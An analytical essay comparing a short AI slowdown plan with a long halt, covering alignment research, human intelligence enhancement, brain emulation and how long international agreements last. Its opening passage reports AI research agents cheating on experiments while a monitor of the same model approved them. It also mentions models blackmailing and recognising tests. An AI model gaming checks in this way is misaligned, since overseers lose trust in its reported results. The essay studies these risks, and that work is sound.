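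The rate of cheating is low, probably partly because of the safeguards, but it includes only the cheating that somebody detected. The AI researchers and the monitor that approved their methods were also the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues warn that each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so some of its advantage was luck.

The results so far are not encouraging for plans in which AIs review one another's research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate cheating in a piece of work. Current agents aren't good enough at it. The paper also found that when people and agents built benchmarks together, people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

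In both of Anthropic's experiments, the agents shared a forum where they could build on each other's methods. This saves them from duplicating work, but if one agent found a shortcut and nobody caught it, the others could adopt it too, and their errors would not be independent.

Developers may be able to make cheating rarer, as Anthropic did with other misbehaviour in 2025. But even a low rate can be a problem at the scale these plans would involve. At 2.4%, a million runs would include 24,000 with cheating, not counting any that the monitors missed.

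### Whether people would notice a wrong answer

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would settle on wrong answers, a prediction that combines most of these worries. This could happen without the AIs deceiving anyone. After years of work, and with enormous benefits waiting, people would be hoping to hear that they could go ahead. They would also be training and selecting AIs partly by whether their answers seemed good.

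The usual reply is that if one alignment method after another failed, governments would have evidence that the problem was harder than they had hoped, and they could halt. For example, under the procedure in *Putting up Bumpers*, developers who keep failing in the same way are supposed to change their plans and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. Soares accepts part of this argument, which is why he doesn't think attempting Plan A would be completely fatal.

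The reply works for failures that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between people knowing they have no solution and wrongly believing they have one. People who know they have no solution have a reason to stop, but those with a persuasive wrong answer have a reason to continue, and Soares expects wrong answers of that kind. A halt would then depend on something going visibly wrong earlier, while the AIs were still weak enough for people to recover.

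Plan A gives people a better chance of seeing such warnings than a company's slowdown does, because outsiders could read the research and the pause at top-expert capability has no fixed end. Who judged the evidence before capabilities rose again would still matter a great deal. Even in the *AI 2027* ending that turns out well, some of OpenBrain's alignment team ask for more time and don't get it.

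People could also test how well they notice errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide mistakes in a large body of alignment research, while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. Governments could run this exercise before relying on any safety case and see what share of the mistakes the reviewers missed. If the share was high, that would be a reason to halt even if all the real research looked excellent. Finding most of the mistakes would be weaker evidence that the reviewers can be relied on, since the exercise tests only the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant.

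## What people could achieve without stronger AI

If people can't trust stronger AI to do alignment research, they will have to do most of it themselves. The long plan assumes that people could learn to align a superintelligence given enough time. Its supporters hope for progress from theory, studies of existing models, new designs that are easier to understand, and making researchers more intelligent. Raising human intelligence would probably take longest, because the most promising methods start with embryos, and the resulting children would have to grow up before they could do research.

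### Theory, existing models and new designs

Theorists ask what it means for a system to have a goal, whether the goal would survive if the system rewrote itself, and how anyone could state what people value precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Good answers would apply to AI that nobody has built yet. Results from experiments on existing models might not, as Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute who has since co-founded the alignment research nonprofit Resolution, argued in an interview with Reed (2026). He thinks the field has neglected theory because AI companies have done so well by trial and error.

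Resolution plans to use mathematical models and small experiments that reproduce the difficulties of supervising something smarter than its supervisor. Even without a complete proof of safety, which Resolution isn't counting on, theorists might show that one family of training methods overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't. Developers would then know which methods to abandon. If every known method hit the same obstacle, governments would have a good reason to slow AI development.

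Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who gave up alignment research to work on raising human intelligence, is much more pessimistic about what today's theorists can do. In *FAQ* (2026), he compares them to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. He thinks the theorists still lack basic ideas about values, intelligence and creativity, and that more money wouldn't help them find those ideas.

A halt would also let researchers study the same models for years, rather than moving on whenever a company released a better one. Neuroscience offers a rough comparison. Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986, but nobody can yet emulate the whole animal faithfully on a computer. One reason, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), is that the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, and only for a few minutes. AI researchers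 can read and change every connection and signal in a model, so they start with far better data. But they still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model, and nobody knows how many years of study they would need to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people eventually to build a superintelligence rather than grow one. Developers currently grow AI by training it and seeing what they get. A builder would know what each part was for and why the whole system would pursue its intended goal. Researchers spent decades trying to write AI by hand before neural networks overtook them, so a builder would have to succeed where many capable people have failed. The work could also be dangerous, because a design that people understood well might be easy to improve. A government that restricted AI research would have to decide how much of this work to allow.

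### Would the research stall?

In 2023, when campaigners were asking for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment research needs advancing models. She reasoned that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so researchers have to see how it fails, correct it and try again. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She also considered alignment and capabilities almost inseparable. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers had made it both better behaved and more useful.

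Her evidence was the field's record before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said its efforts failed. Other researchers studied "assistance games", in which an AI tries to help a person whose preferences it has to work out, but developers have made little use of this research in modern systems. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

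Events since 2023 support part of this argument. Developers found many of the worst known faults, including blackmail and recognising when they are being tested, in models stronger than GPT-4, so a long pause in 2023 would have prevented researchers from studying them. But the same faults suggest that she was too optimistic about progress on alignment. If a pause began in late 2026, researchers would have plenty of misbehaviour to study and AI agents that still cheat when they do research, so they would probably not run out of experimental work for years.

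Very few people worked on alignment theory before 2020, so their failure is weak evidence about what thousands could do with government money. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, a small group would probably have failed anyway. Their failure also doesn't show that the methods that replaced theirs will work on a superintelligence.

Supporters of a halt also point out that governments could let developers resume scaling if research got stuck, whereas people might be unable to undo the building of a misaligned superintelligence. This reply is good if researchers know they are stuck. But in the kind of winter that Belrose describes, they would believe they were making progress and might recommend going ahead based on an untested theory.

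A related worry is that findings about today's AI won't apply to later kinds, since most work on systems before the transformer didn't carry over. Critics of a halt have compared it to trying to make jet airliners safe while everyone still flies turboprops. The usual answer is that nobody has made today's AI safe yet. Irving gives an example of how easily good behaviour fails to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions, but when they also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

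Irving expects a much bigger change when AI becomes better than the people supervising it, and all the existing evidence comes from AI below that level. The short plan has an advantage here, because letting AI advance to top-expert level would narrow the gap between the models people can test and the superintelligence they need to align. Some gap would remain, so people following either plan would need some understanding that also applies to AI more capable than the models they had tested.

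### Why some people want to raise human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but probably not by people at today's level of ability. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (from If Anyone Builds It), they argue that researchers who believe they have a solution are too often wrong, as alchemists were when they felt sure they were close to making gold. Scientists normally discover such mistakes through experiments, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone.

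Yudkowsky and Soares take Einstein as evidence that people can sometimes do better. He worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before satellites carried clocks that could confirm it. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when those ideas would fail. Those abilities would address Wentworth's and Soares's worry that people working with AI would accept a persuasive wrong answer.

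AI could also be smarter than today's researchers, but people have an advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares call being "pre-aligned". A modestly smarter person would have much the same brain and emotions as anyone else. Such people would need to be capable enough to design an aligned superintelligence, but they would not have to become superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such a group might try to seize power, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

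*If Anyone Builds It* calls enhancement the most promising of several options, but says that whether it would work is very uncertain. Even a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, so AI companies would have to stop first. The companion page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that if these researchers couldn't solve alignment, they might still design better treaties and institutions.

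Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, also favours a long pause combined with human enhancement. He thinks people have to solve the technical problem and also answer questions such as what is valuable and how anyone could tell. People can judge answers to such questions only by thinking about them, and AI might learn to sway human judgement before it learned to make real progress on them. Each generation of enhanced people could speed up the remaining work, so he thinks the later years of a long pause could be worth more than the early ones.

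One objection is that making people smarter might lead more of them to build dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), also by Benson-Tilsen, answers with a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. He also expects smarter researchers to see the danger more clearly, though he concedes that clever people can deceive themselves. Some of the most capable people alive are building AI now, so that part of his answer isn't very reassuring. The objection matters less under a halt, because the law would forbid that work.

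### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. For years, clinics have tested embryos for serious genetic disorders. Some companies now also predict traits such as height by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (December 2026) reported that the American company Nucleus Genomics offered predictions of intelligence.

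Nucleus Genomics' model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, which notes that the estimate doesn't prove any real benefit. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, and the prediction is right, picking the highest embryo instead of a random one would raise the child's IQ by about seven points on average. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided and reports that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless.

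An average gain of seven IQ points is far too small to produce people one step beyond Einstein. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 30,000 has an IQ above 160. Among children whose average was seven points higher, about one in 5,000 would. Embryo selection could therefore produce more exceptional researchers if many parents used it, but hardly anyone beyond the existing human range. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that access is already unequal, since some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

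### Stronger changes to the germline

Larger gains would need several rounds of selection or editing before a child is born. In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best of several embryos, turn some of its cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and choose again. Each round would add to the previous gain, and scientists would not have to wait for a generation to grow up between rounds.

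Benson-Tilsen describes several newer versions, in which scientists might select among cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm, assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes, or edit a line of cells repeatedly with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. All of these require a way to turn the altered cells into healthy eggs, sperm or embryos, with the right chemical marks to control which genes are active. No one has used these methods to raise a person's intelligence. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison.

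Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers can already tell from data on living people which variants to choose. That would leave problems mostly in stem cell biology, where researchers can test methods on animals and learn quickly from failures. IVF patients and research on inherited disease also give the field money and customers. The disputes over embryo testing suggest he may be too confident about the genetics. Variants that predict small differences among existing people might also add up to much less than expected if hundreds were combined.

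One optimist guesses there is an even chance of a working method within three to five years. The children would then need time to grow up, for which Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* thinks it would take 20 to 25 years for someone born now to become an active researcher. The longer figure seems more realistic for alignment, since even gifted people need time to learn a field. If the method took five years to develop, the first of these children would start work around the early 2050s.

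Benson-Tilsen grants that all this would be almost useless if dangerous AI arrived within 15 years. He still wants to start early, because bringing a solution forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, until something makes the world safe. Reaching safety in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the total risk by about five percentage points (0.95^40 − 0.95^50). If the yearly chance is 10%, the reduction is about one percentage point.

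### Enhancing adults

Enhancing people who are already researchers would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The possibilities include drugs, gene editing in the brain, transplanted stem cells, and brain–computer interfaces, which connect electrodes in the brain to a machine. Benson-Tilsen would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop them. Without such an effort, he expects them to take decades, because nobody has good reason to think any current method would greatly raise intelligence.

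He explains why progress would be slow. Someone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year for a single result, whereas geneticists can learn from millions of people who already carry different variants. Volunteers may also get better at intelligence tests just by practising. Researchers can use animals to test whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person a better mathematician. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and hard to reach through the skull and the blood–brain barrier.

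A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* doubts that brain–computer interfaces would help much. People seem to be limited by how fast they think rather than by how fast they exchange information with a computer, and many differences in ability arise while the brain is first developing. An interface might be more useful for checking whether national leaders are telling the truth about an AI treaty.

### Emulating a brain

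Brain emulation would reproduce a human brain in software closely enough that the software could think like a person. An emulation would not need a childhood, and people could copy it. To make one, scientists would have to record how neurons behave, map how they connect, and build a working model from that data.

Researchers have made partial models of very small brains. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain to reproduce how it responds to sugar. The virtual fly couldn't fly, learn or socialise. The same year, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. They had to guess most of the wiring, and the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a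 lack of experimental data, rather than of hardware or algorithms.

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking a map of the mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks scientists could make the whole map in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and AI that traces neurons. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s. He thinks a human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s at best, though it could take 20 to 50 years longer. AI would speed up some steps, but he doubts it would shorten the whole process much, because scientists would still have to prepare and image brain tissue.

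Even that might not produce a researcher. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, combining data from many brains, rather than a copy of a particular scientist. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) stresses that nobody knows the rules for how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Without those rules, an emulation could react for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. The memo also estimates that running one emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. That is at least 600 times the size at which monitoring of a group of chips would start under MIRI's agreement.

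*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that people shouldn't pursue it, even though a finished emulation might be more or less aligned. One reason is that what scientists learn about the brain along the way could help somebody build dangerous AI before an emulation is finished. The 2026 memo estimates that this effect would be tiny, with $100 million spent on emulation bringing advanced AI forward by about a day. That estimate may not hold for a programme costing hundreds of times as much.

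| Method | State in 2025–2026 | When the people or emulations could do research |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | On sale, with disputed predictions of intelligence | 20 to 25 years after birth |
| Stronger germline changes | Not yet possible; researchers are developing the parts | Perhaps the early 2050s, if the method takes five years |
| Adult enhancement | No method known to give a large gain | Soon after treatment, but developing one may take decades |
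| Brain emulation | Partial models of worms and flies | Late 2040s at best, possibly the end of the century |

None of these dates is a reliable forecast. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen's 2024 survey of the field, includes a table of numbers that he repeatedly labels as made up. Still, people who count on enhancement talk about a halt of decades because, on dates like these, a ten-year delay would end while the first enhanced children were still at primary school.

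### Using AI frozen at today's level

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using the models that existed when a halt began. Models are already so strong at mathematics that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with a computer checking every step. People are also still learning how to use models, and Irving thinks they would keep finding ways to get more out of existing ones if all new training stopped for ten years.

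Theoretical alignment research may benefit most from today's AI. Reed reports that Irving considers it unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. A team of mathematicians with today's AI would be far better equipped than MIRI was before 2020, though they would still have to decide which theorems mattered.

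Frozen models would also be easier to understand. Researchers could spend years finding out when a particular model cheats or makes mistakes, and a newer one wouldn't make their findings obsolete. The model could still mislead them in ways nobody had noticed, but further training wouldn't make it better at doing so.

How much this narrows the gap between the plans depends on which work stronger AI could take over. In the earlier example of 30 years' work, if today's AI could do half the work ten times faster than people, the total would fall to 16.5 years. That is an overall speed-up of 1.8 times, close to METR's estimate for recent capabilities progress at Anthropic, although alignment research might go more slowly. A much faster AI that could do only the same half would save at most another year and a half.

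Top-expert-level AI would save much more time if it could also take over some of the judgements that people now have to make. If people had to do only 20% of the work, the total could fall to about six years. So most of the short plan's advantage in speed comes from giving AI the work that is hardest to check, which is also the work critics least trust it to do.

Frozen AI also affects how much the long plan needs enhancement. If it cut 30 years of work to 16.5, ordinary researchers would finish before the first enhanced children were old enough to help. Enhancement would matter more for a much larger problem. With the same help from AI, 300 years of work would take 165 years, or 57 if enhanced researchers arrived after 30 years and made the remaining work go five times faster. The factor of five is invented, and even 57 years is longer than most people expect any agreement to last. Yudkowsky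 and Soares would also object to the calculation, because they doubt that today's researchers would reach the right answer in 165 years, or recognise it if they did.

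## Who must agree, and how long an agreement would last

Both plans need a period in which nobody builds superintelligence. A developer that stops alone gains only as much time as its rivals take to catch up, so how long that period lasts depends first on who takes part. The table's figures for the United States, and for the United States and China together, are MIRI's 2025 estimates from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

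| Who stops | Time until somebody else catches up |
|---|---|
| One leading company | Its lead over the next company, probably a few months at most |
| Every company in the United States | About six months |
| The United States and China | Perhaps a couple of years, without wider enforcement |
| Nearly every country | As long as the agreement holds |

Rivals that caught up would still have to develop superintelligence, and MIRI considers it unclear how long that would take. But someone would have to do that remaining work even without a halt, so the halt delays superintelligence by roughly the time rivals need to catch up.

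A pause by one company would gain the least time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies. If one stopped, the other two would carry on, and its customers and some of its researchers would probably move to them. Gul also counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so a deal between a few laboratories would not be enough. The Chinese government would have to enforce a halt on all the developers in China.

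If the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would be in another country. MIRI expects that the two governments could bring in nearly every other country with sanctions and incentives such as access to chips. Plan A is also optimistic about this. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power. They would want exemptions, technology or security guarantees in return for joining, and some of them make the chips or chipmaking machines that an agreement would have to control.

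### How far behind China is

MIRI's figure of six months has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

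Other evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release models this way. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap in performance had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record, but closing the last 3% could take weeks or years. The gap may be larger for some dangerous abilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's July model did significantly worse than the newest frontier models on preliminary tests of hacking ability. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

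American restrictions could put Chinese AI models further behind. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

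Chinese developers also learn from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the size of the gap today is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, data and researchers, and some from distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could copy them only until they had caught up.

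Chinese developers might also take longer to catch up than the usual estimates. A model that is seven months behind matches what American models could do seven months ago. If Chinese developers progress half as fast as American ones did in that time, they will need fourteen months to reach the current American level. Such a difference is plausible, since METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. But Chinese companies could catch up sooner if they obtained more chips or hired researchers whose American employers had stopped.

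A halt by the United States alone might therefore delay superintelligence by a few months to a little over a year. That could be enough for a slowdown like the one in *AI 2027*, but not for Plan A or any version of the long plan.

### How likely an agreement is to last

An agreement between many countries could allow much more time, but only while it worked. Eli Lifland estimates, with wide margins of error, a roughly 35–40% risk that an agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within five years, with the two outcomes contributing about equally. A co-author cites a figure of about 50% within ten years from the scenario's supplement on this subject, which Friedman gives as roughly 48%.

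These estimates rest on judgement because nobody has tried an agreement like this. Another of Plan A's authors says that such agreements often broke down in the team's war games, which is his main reason for doubting that a halt could last 30 years. War games can reveal unforeseen ways an agreement might fail, but they are less useful for estimating how often agreements would fail, because the results depend on which crises the organisers include and how the players behave.

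If the risk were 50% in every decade, an agreement would have a 25% chance of staying effective for 20 years and a 12.5% chance of staying effective for 30 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). For an even chance of staying effective for 30 years, the risk would have to be only about 21% per decade. Lifland expects that in about half of the failures the agreement would be weakened, so a damaged agreement might survive for longer and still slow development somewhat.

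However, the project's own figures suggest that the risk would fall over time. A steady risk of 35–40% every five years would add up to 58–64% over ten years, but the project's ten-year estimate is 50%. For both estimates to be right, an agreement that survived its first five years would have only about a 17–23% chance of declining in the next five.

There are good reasons to expect an agreement's risk of failing to fall over time. Inspectors would gain experience, and governments would learn which alarms to ignore. Surviving is also evidence that an agreement was well made. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be fragile, with an 80% chance of failing in any decade, or sturdy, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that nobody can tell which kind it is at the start. The risk of failure in the first decade is then 50%. But four out of five agreements that survive that decade will be sturdy,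 so the risk in the second decade is 32%.

The risk could also rise. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would make the agreement harder to enforce each year. The United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections in 30 years, and a president who had never seen a dangerous AI might question whether the restrictions were needed. MIRI adds that leaders might come to fear that a secret project would build superintelligence despite the agreement. They would then have to weigh that risk against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

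The table shows how much these possibilities matter. The 70% in the last row is only an illustration.

| Risk of decline | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every decade | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Equal chances of a fragile or a sturdy agreement | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 50% in the first decade, 70% in each later one | 50% | 15% | 4.5% |

All three rows begin with the same decade, so even a good estimate for Plan A's ten years would leave the prospects of a 30-year halt very uncertain.

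### What earlier agreements suggest

The closest precedents are probably the treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. START took effect in 1994 and lasted its full 15 years. After a 14-month gap, New START replaced it in 2011 and also lasted its full 15 years. But its inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By Lifland's standard, which counts serious weakening, the treaty arguably declined after nine to twelve years.

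New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not take up the proposal. The two countries may now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The treaties nevertheless lasted through several changes of leader and periods of very bad relations. But they required less than either AI plan does, because both countries kept enough weapons to destroy each other and neither had to give up a technology that might have put it far ahead.

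The Iran nuclear deal failed much sooner. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the deal took effect in January 2016. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Even when inspections show that one country is complying, the other side may decide to leave.

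The deal was also easy to leave. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, the deal's negotiators made it a political agreement so that it would not need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, as a treaty would. A president acting alone could start an AI agreement more quickly, but the next president could end it just as quickly. In other countries, too, signing a treaty does not guarantee ratification. The centre studied the gap between signing and ratifying in 128 arms control agreements and found that 33 countries have signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, without ratifying it.

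The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more encouraging, at least about how long an agreement can last. It has been in force since 1970, and nearly every country belongs to it. As Scher describes the bargain, the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while other countries give up the bomb but can use nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is fewer than people feared in the 1960s. But an AI agreement might fail completely if even one country built a misaligned superintelligence.

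MIRI's proposals are meant to prevent countries from leaving the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can leave that treaty with three months' notice and keep whatever it has built, but a country leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give up its chips. Under Article XV of the earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It*, it would also lose its machines for making advanced chips. These terms might discourage countries from leaving, but someone would still have to enforce them against a country that refused to comply.

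People who think a halt is achievable often mention human cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys about two decades later, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries ban it, though there is no worldwide treaty, only a non-binding United Nations declaration from 2005. This shows that people can leave a technology alone for 30 years without elaborate inspections. But cloning people would not bring great wealth or military advantage, and most people find the idea repellent. A Chinese scientist broke the similar taboo against editing babies' genes, where the reward was a little more tempting.

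These cases don't give a reliable failure rate. The agreements that lasted longest either left the main powers with the weapons they wanted or covered something few people wanted to do. Agreements that limited what rivals wanted and depended on continued trust between them worked properly for two to fifteen years. That fits the project's estimate for the first decade reasonably well, and suggests that anyone counting on an AI agreement to last 30 years should explain why it would last longer than these did.

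### If the agreement failed after three years

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because an agreement might fail early. Suppose one began in 2029 and collapsed in 2032. Under Plan A, the two governments would have halted new training for about a year and then raised capabilities carefully for two. During those two years, researchers would have had better AI to study and to help with alignment research. Lifland thinks the AI would also have helped governments make better decisions. Under Plan S, people would have gained the same three years but got much less useful work out of AI. He still thinks this would be better than no agreement.

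Plan A's advantage would be smaller if the agreement collapsed after three years rather than ten. Suppose the AI that exists when the agreement begins doubles the speed of alignment research, and the AI available in Plan A's second and third years triples it. Before the collapse, Plan A would produce the equivalent of eight years of research at human pace (2 + 3 + 3), and Plan S would produce six (2 + 2 + 2). These multipliers are invented, and some supporters of Plan S would call them too generous, because they think alignment research is held back by work that AI does not do well. Plan A's advantage would be greater if researchers could apply little of what they learned from weaker AI to stronger AI.

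If the agreement collapsed, Plan A would leave people less time than Plan S to use what they had learned. In the project's timetable, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, about a year after the halt began. If Plan S collapsed in 2032, AI would still be close to its 2029 level, so the race to superintelligence might also take about a year. If Plan A collapsed, the race would start from stronger AI. The project estimates that racing from top-expert-level AI to superintelligence would take two months, so a race starting somewhat below that level might take between two months and a year. Computing power built up during the agreement could shorten the race under either plan.

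The United States would probably have a smaller lead too, especially under Plan A, because companies would have published their research and, as Friedman points out, Chinese firms would have had time to catch up. Under Plan S, American companies could keep more of their methods secret, but Chinese auditors would have worked inside their projects and Chinese chipmakers would have had three more years to improve. A small lead would make a last-minute slowdown harder, because neither country could stop for long without falling behind.

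So if the agreement collapsed early, developers under Plan A would know more about alignment but face a more dangerous race. Lifland's argument depends on that knowledge being worth more than the lost time. It may well be worth more if three years of research have produced an alignment method that developers can adopt quickly. If the research has only shown that alignment is harder than they thought, they would probably prefer to be further from superintelligence.

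A failed agreement could also leave people worse off than no agreement. One of Plan A's authors warns that a badly run slowdown might use up public support and a cautious country's lead, and leave more chips for a later race. He still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than nothing. Some benefits could also outlast a failed agreement. For example, if the inspection equipment had worked for three years, governments could negotiate a second agreement much faster.

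### Which plan would hold longer

Lifland guesses that Plan S would be more likely to fail than Plan A, though he isn't confident. Better AI could help people develop technology that makes an agreement more stable. In Plan A's scenario, officials can eventually take reliable lie-detector tests, so a leader who wanted to cheat would first need an excuse for refusing one. People would also get richer under Plan A, which would give them a reason to keep the agreement, whereas under Plan S the benefits they were giving up would become more obvious each year.

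Lifland grants that progress in AI could destabilise an agreement in other ways. Supporters of Plan S argue that a halt is a natural stopping point, which both governments can recognise without further negotiation, and that beyond it they would have to agree on each new limit. Under Plan A, each of these decisions would give either government another chance to accuse the other of seeking an advantage. One supporter of a halt also wants several years without new training, rather than the one year in Plan A, to break the companies' momentum and establish that training a new AI is dangerous.

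The timing of the risk weakens Lifland's case somewhat. He estimates that most of the first decade's risk falls in the first five years, before AI reaches top-expert level in the scenario. Technology that made the agreement much more stable in the second five years would come too late to prevent most of the failures he expects. It could make a big difference to a longer agreement, but supporters of a long halt don't want to build the AI that would help create it.

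The AI Futures Project doesn't treat the question as settled. In a discussion of its announcement, a team member called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Lifland would consider the plans close in value if the risk of decline were very low.

### Whether either plan could start now

None of the declarations and commitments of autumn 2026 limits how capable AI may become. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has the firmest deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors inside the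 leading American companies would be useful for any later slowdown, but the commitments don't require one and don't cover Chinese developers.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most to both plans, did not sign either.

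Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't make governments negotiate. A year would also be very fast for a treaty, though not impossible after a frightening incident.

China has publicly expressed more alarm about AI. In November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute,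 called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, although the promised legislation and standards don't amount to an offer to stop AI development.

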